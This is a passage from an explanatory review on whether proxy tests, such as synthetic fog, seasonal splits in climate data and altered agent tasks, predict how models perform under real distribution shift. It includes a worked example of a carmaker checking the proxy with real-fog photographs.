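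*DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) applies the more favourable finding, which comes from segmentation, to two tasks where it has not been checked. The paper tests models for disparity estimation, which match points between the pictures from two side-by-side cameras to work out distance. No labelled pictures in real bad weather exist for this task, so the main text relies on the segmentation result. An appendix calls it "a safe assumption" that the same holds for optical flow, which tracks movement between frames. Even for segmentation, the result was weak for fog.

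*DISPBENCH* reports that two model designs ranked differently on corrupted computer-generated scenes than on corrupted real street scenes, and concludes that driving simulators cannot provide evidence about the real world. Two designs are far too few to support that conclusion, and the computer-generated scenes show everyday objects flying through the air, which driving simulators do not produce.

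### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

A tester can also look for a real shift inside the reference data. A climate emulator has to work in future decades, but any long record contains winters and summers, which obey the same laws of physics. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues tested whether the loss from one season to another predicts the loss from an older climate to a newer one in *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026).

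They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, and 200 small neural networks with different sizes and training settings. Each network predicted a month's rainfall at one place from the air temperature, the height of a pressure level in the atmosphere, and the total water vapour overhead. In each of four regions, the researchers trained every design twice:

- on one season from all the years 1979 to 2025, with the opposite season as the test;
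- on all months from 1979 to 1988, with the months from 2019 to 2025 as the test.

They excluded designs that had failed to learn the training data, then compared the two test errors across the rest. In three of the four regions, designs with a lower error on the opposite season also tended to have a lower error in the later climate, and the relationship was statistically significant. The relationship was unreliable where the climate shift was weak compared with the seasonal one. In those cases, all the designs performed about equally well in the newer climate, so the differences between them were mostly noise that the seasonal test could not predict.

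Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose a way to recognise this situation in advance. They divide each design's test error by its training error. If this ratio hardly varies between designs under climate change, the seasonal test can't rank them. However, calculating the ratio requires labelled data from the later climate, which nobody has for 2050, so a tester could only estimate it from past climate change.

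The evidence also has the same gap as the segmentation study. A design that is better at predicting rainfall in general would do well in both tests, and the researchers' only adjustment for this was to drop the failed runs. The seasonal data ran to 2025, so they included the later climate in which the seasonal score was supposed to predict performance. A fairer test would have used only seasons from 1979 to 1988. Because the researchers retrained each design for each test, the result applies to designs and training settings. It doesn't show that a trained emulator's score on an unfamiliar season predicts its own future error.

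A second experiment used larger emulators and a better score. The data came from ClimSim, a ten-year simulation with a steady climate. The researchers trained seven designs on each season in four regions, with three runs of each, which gave 336 models. They tested every model on the other three seasons, for 1,008 results. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by that of a model trained on the test season itself:

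relative error = error of the model from season i on season j / error of the model from season j on season j

If a winter model has an error of 6 on summer data and a summer model has an error of 4, the relative error is 1.5. Like the comparison models in *JEPA-TTT*, this ratio is a way to tell whether the task is harder or the model is brittle.

Relative error generally rose with the statistical distance between the seasons, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.57 in the four regions. But winter-trained models predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from winter overall. Spring was closer than autumn to winter in the temperatures that mattered for that prediction. In some cases, autumn-trained models predicted changes in summer clouds better than summer-trained models did.

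Current emulators lose accuracy in this experiment when the season changes. The simulated climate never warms, so the experiment can't show whether that loss predicts anything about a warmer world. The only evidence that it does comes from the rainfall networks.

### When the reference score predicts well enough

If the reference score already predicts performance under the real shift, the carmaker can use it to choose between classifiers without adding artificial fog. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that, under certain conditions, models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data. They also cite *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal and colleagues, 2025), which concerns how noisy data can disrupt this relationship.

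How well these tests predict behaviour under real shifts also seems to depend on the task. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), earlier research on language models found that accuracy on familiar data did not straightforwardly predict accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The relationship can also fail when the models differ only slightly. The line in the ImageNet study covers models from AlexNet to far better ones, and across such a wide range almost any measure of ability will predict any other. Subel and Zanna compared saved copies of a single ocean emulator and found that the link between ordinary error and response to another climate ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is making a similar comparison, and so needs the adapted data more than one choosing between models of very different ability.

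For language-model agents, the real data would be failure rates in actual use. A convincing study would run several agents on original and altered tasks, deploy them on similar work, and check whether the agents that lost more on the altered tasks also failed more often than their original scores would predict. This is hard to arrange because different products attract different requests, and someone has to judge which real tasks failed. The agent results described earlier don't include this comparison. Zhou and colleagues, for example, based their changes on documented failures, but that doesn't show whether agents with larger drops on the test also fail more often for their users.

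### Conditions for using a nearby test as a proxy

The adapted data should reproduce the part of the real change that causes the errors. The results for snow suggest that looking realistic to a person matters less. The carmaker's fog program greys near and distant signs equally, so it would probably rank classifiers badly if they mainly miss distant signs in real fog.

The new model should also resemble the models that established the relationship. The models furthest from the line in the ImageNet study were trained differently from the rest, either on much more data or on adversarial examples. A proxy checked on ordinary classifiers likewise may not work for a classifier trained on artificial fog.

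A generated test set can be checked against a real shift only if that shift affects some models more than others, because otherwise there is no difference between models to predict. The models used for the check should also be about as similar to each other as the ones the tester wants to compare.

The carmaker can check most of this with a modest amount of real data. Suppose it has 12 older classifiers, similar in design to the new one, and 1,000 labelled photographs taken in real fog. It predicts each classifier's real-fog score from its clear-air score, using a line fitted to the other 11. These predictions typically miss by 5 points. It then adds the artificial-fog score to the calculation. If the typical miss falls to 2 points, the artificial fog is useful. If it stays at 5, the clear-air score was enough. Cao and colleagues similarly checked whether synthetic starts improved agreement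 with closed-loop driving scores.

Even the better result leaves a margin of error. If the calculation predicts 83% for the new classifier, a typical miss of 2 points means the true score could easily be 79% or 87%. The prediction may be accurate enough to choose between this classifier and one predicted to score 70%, but not to show that the classifier meets a requirement of 80%. For that, the carmaker would have to test it on the real photographs.

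If there are no photographs in real fog, the carmaker could run the same check on another kind of weather, such as snow. A good result would show that its general approach can work, but success with one kind of weather is weak evidence for another. In the segmentation study, results on artificial snow predicted results on real snow well, while results on artificial fog did not predict results on real fog.
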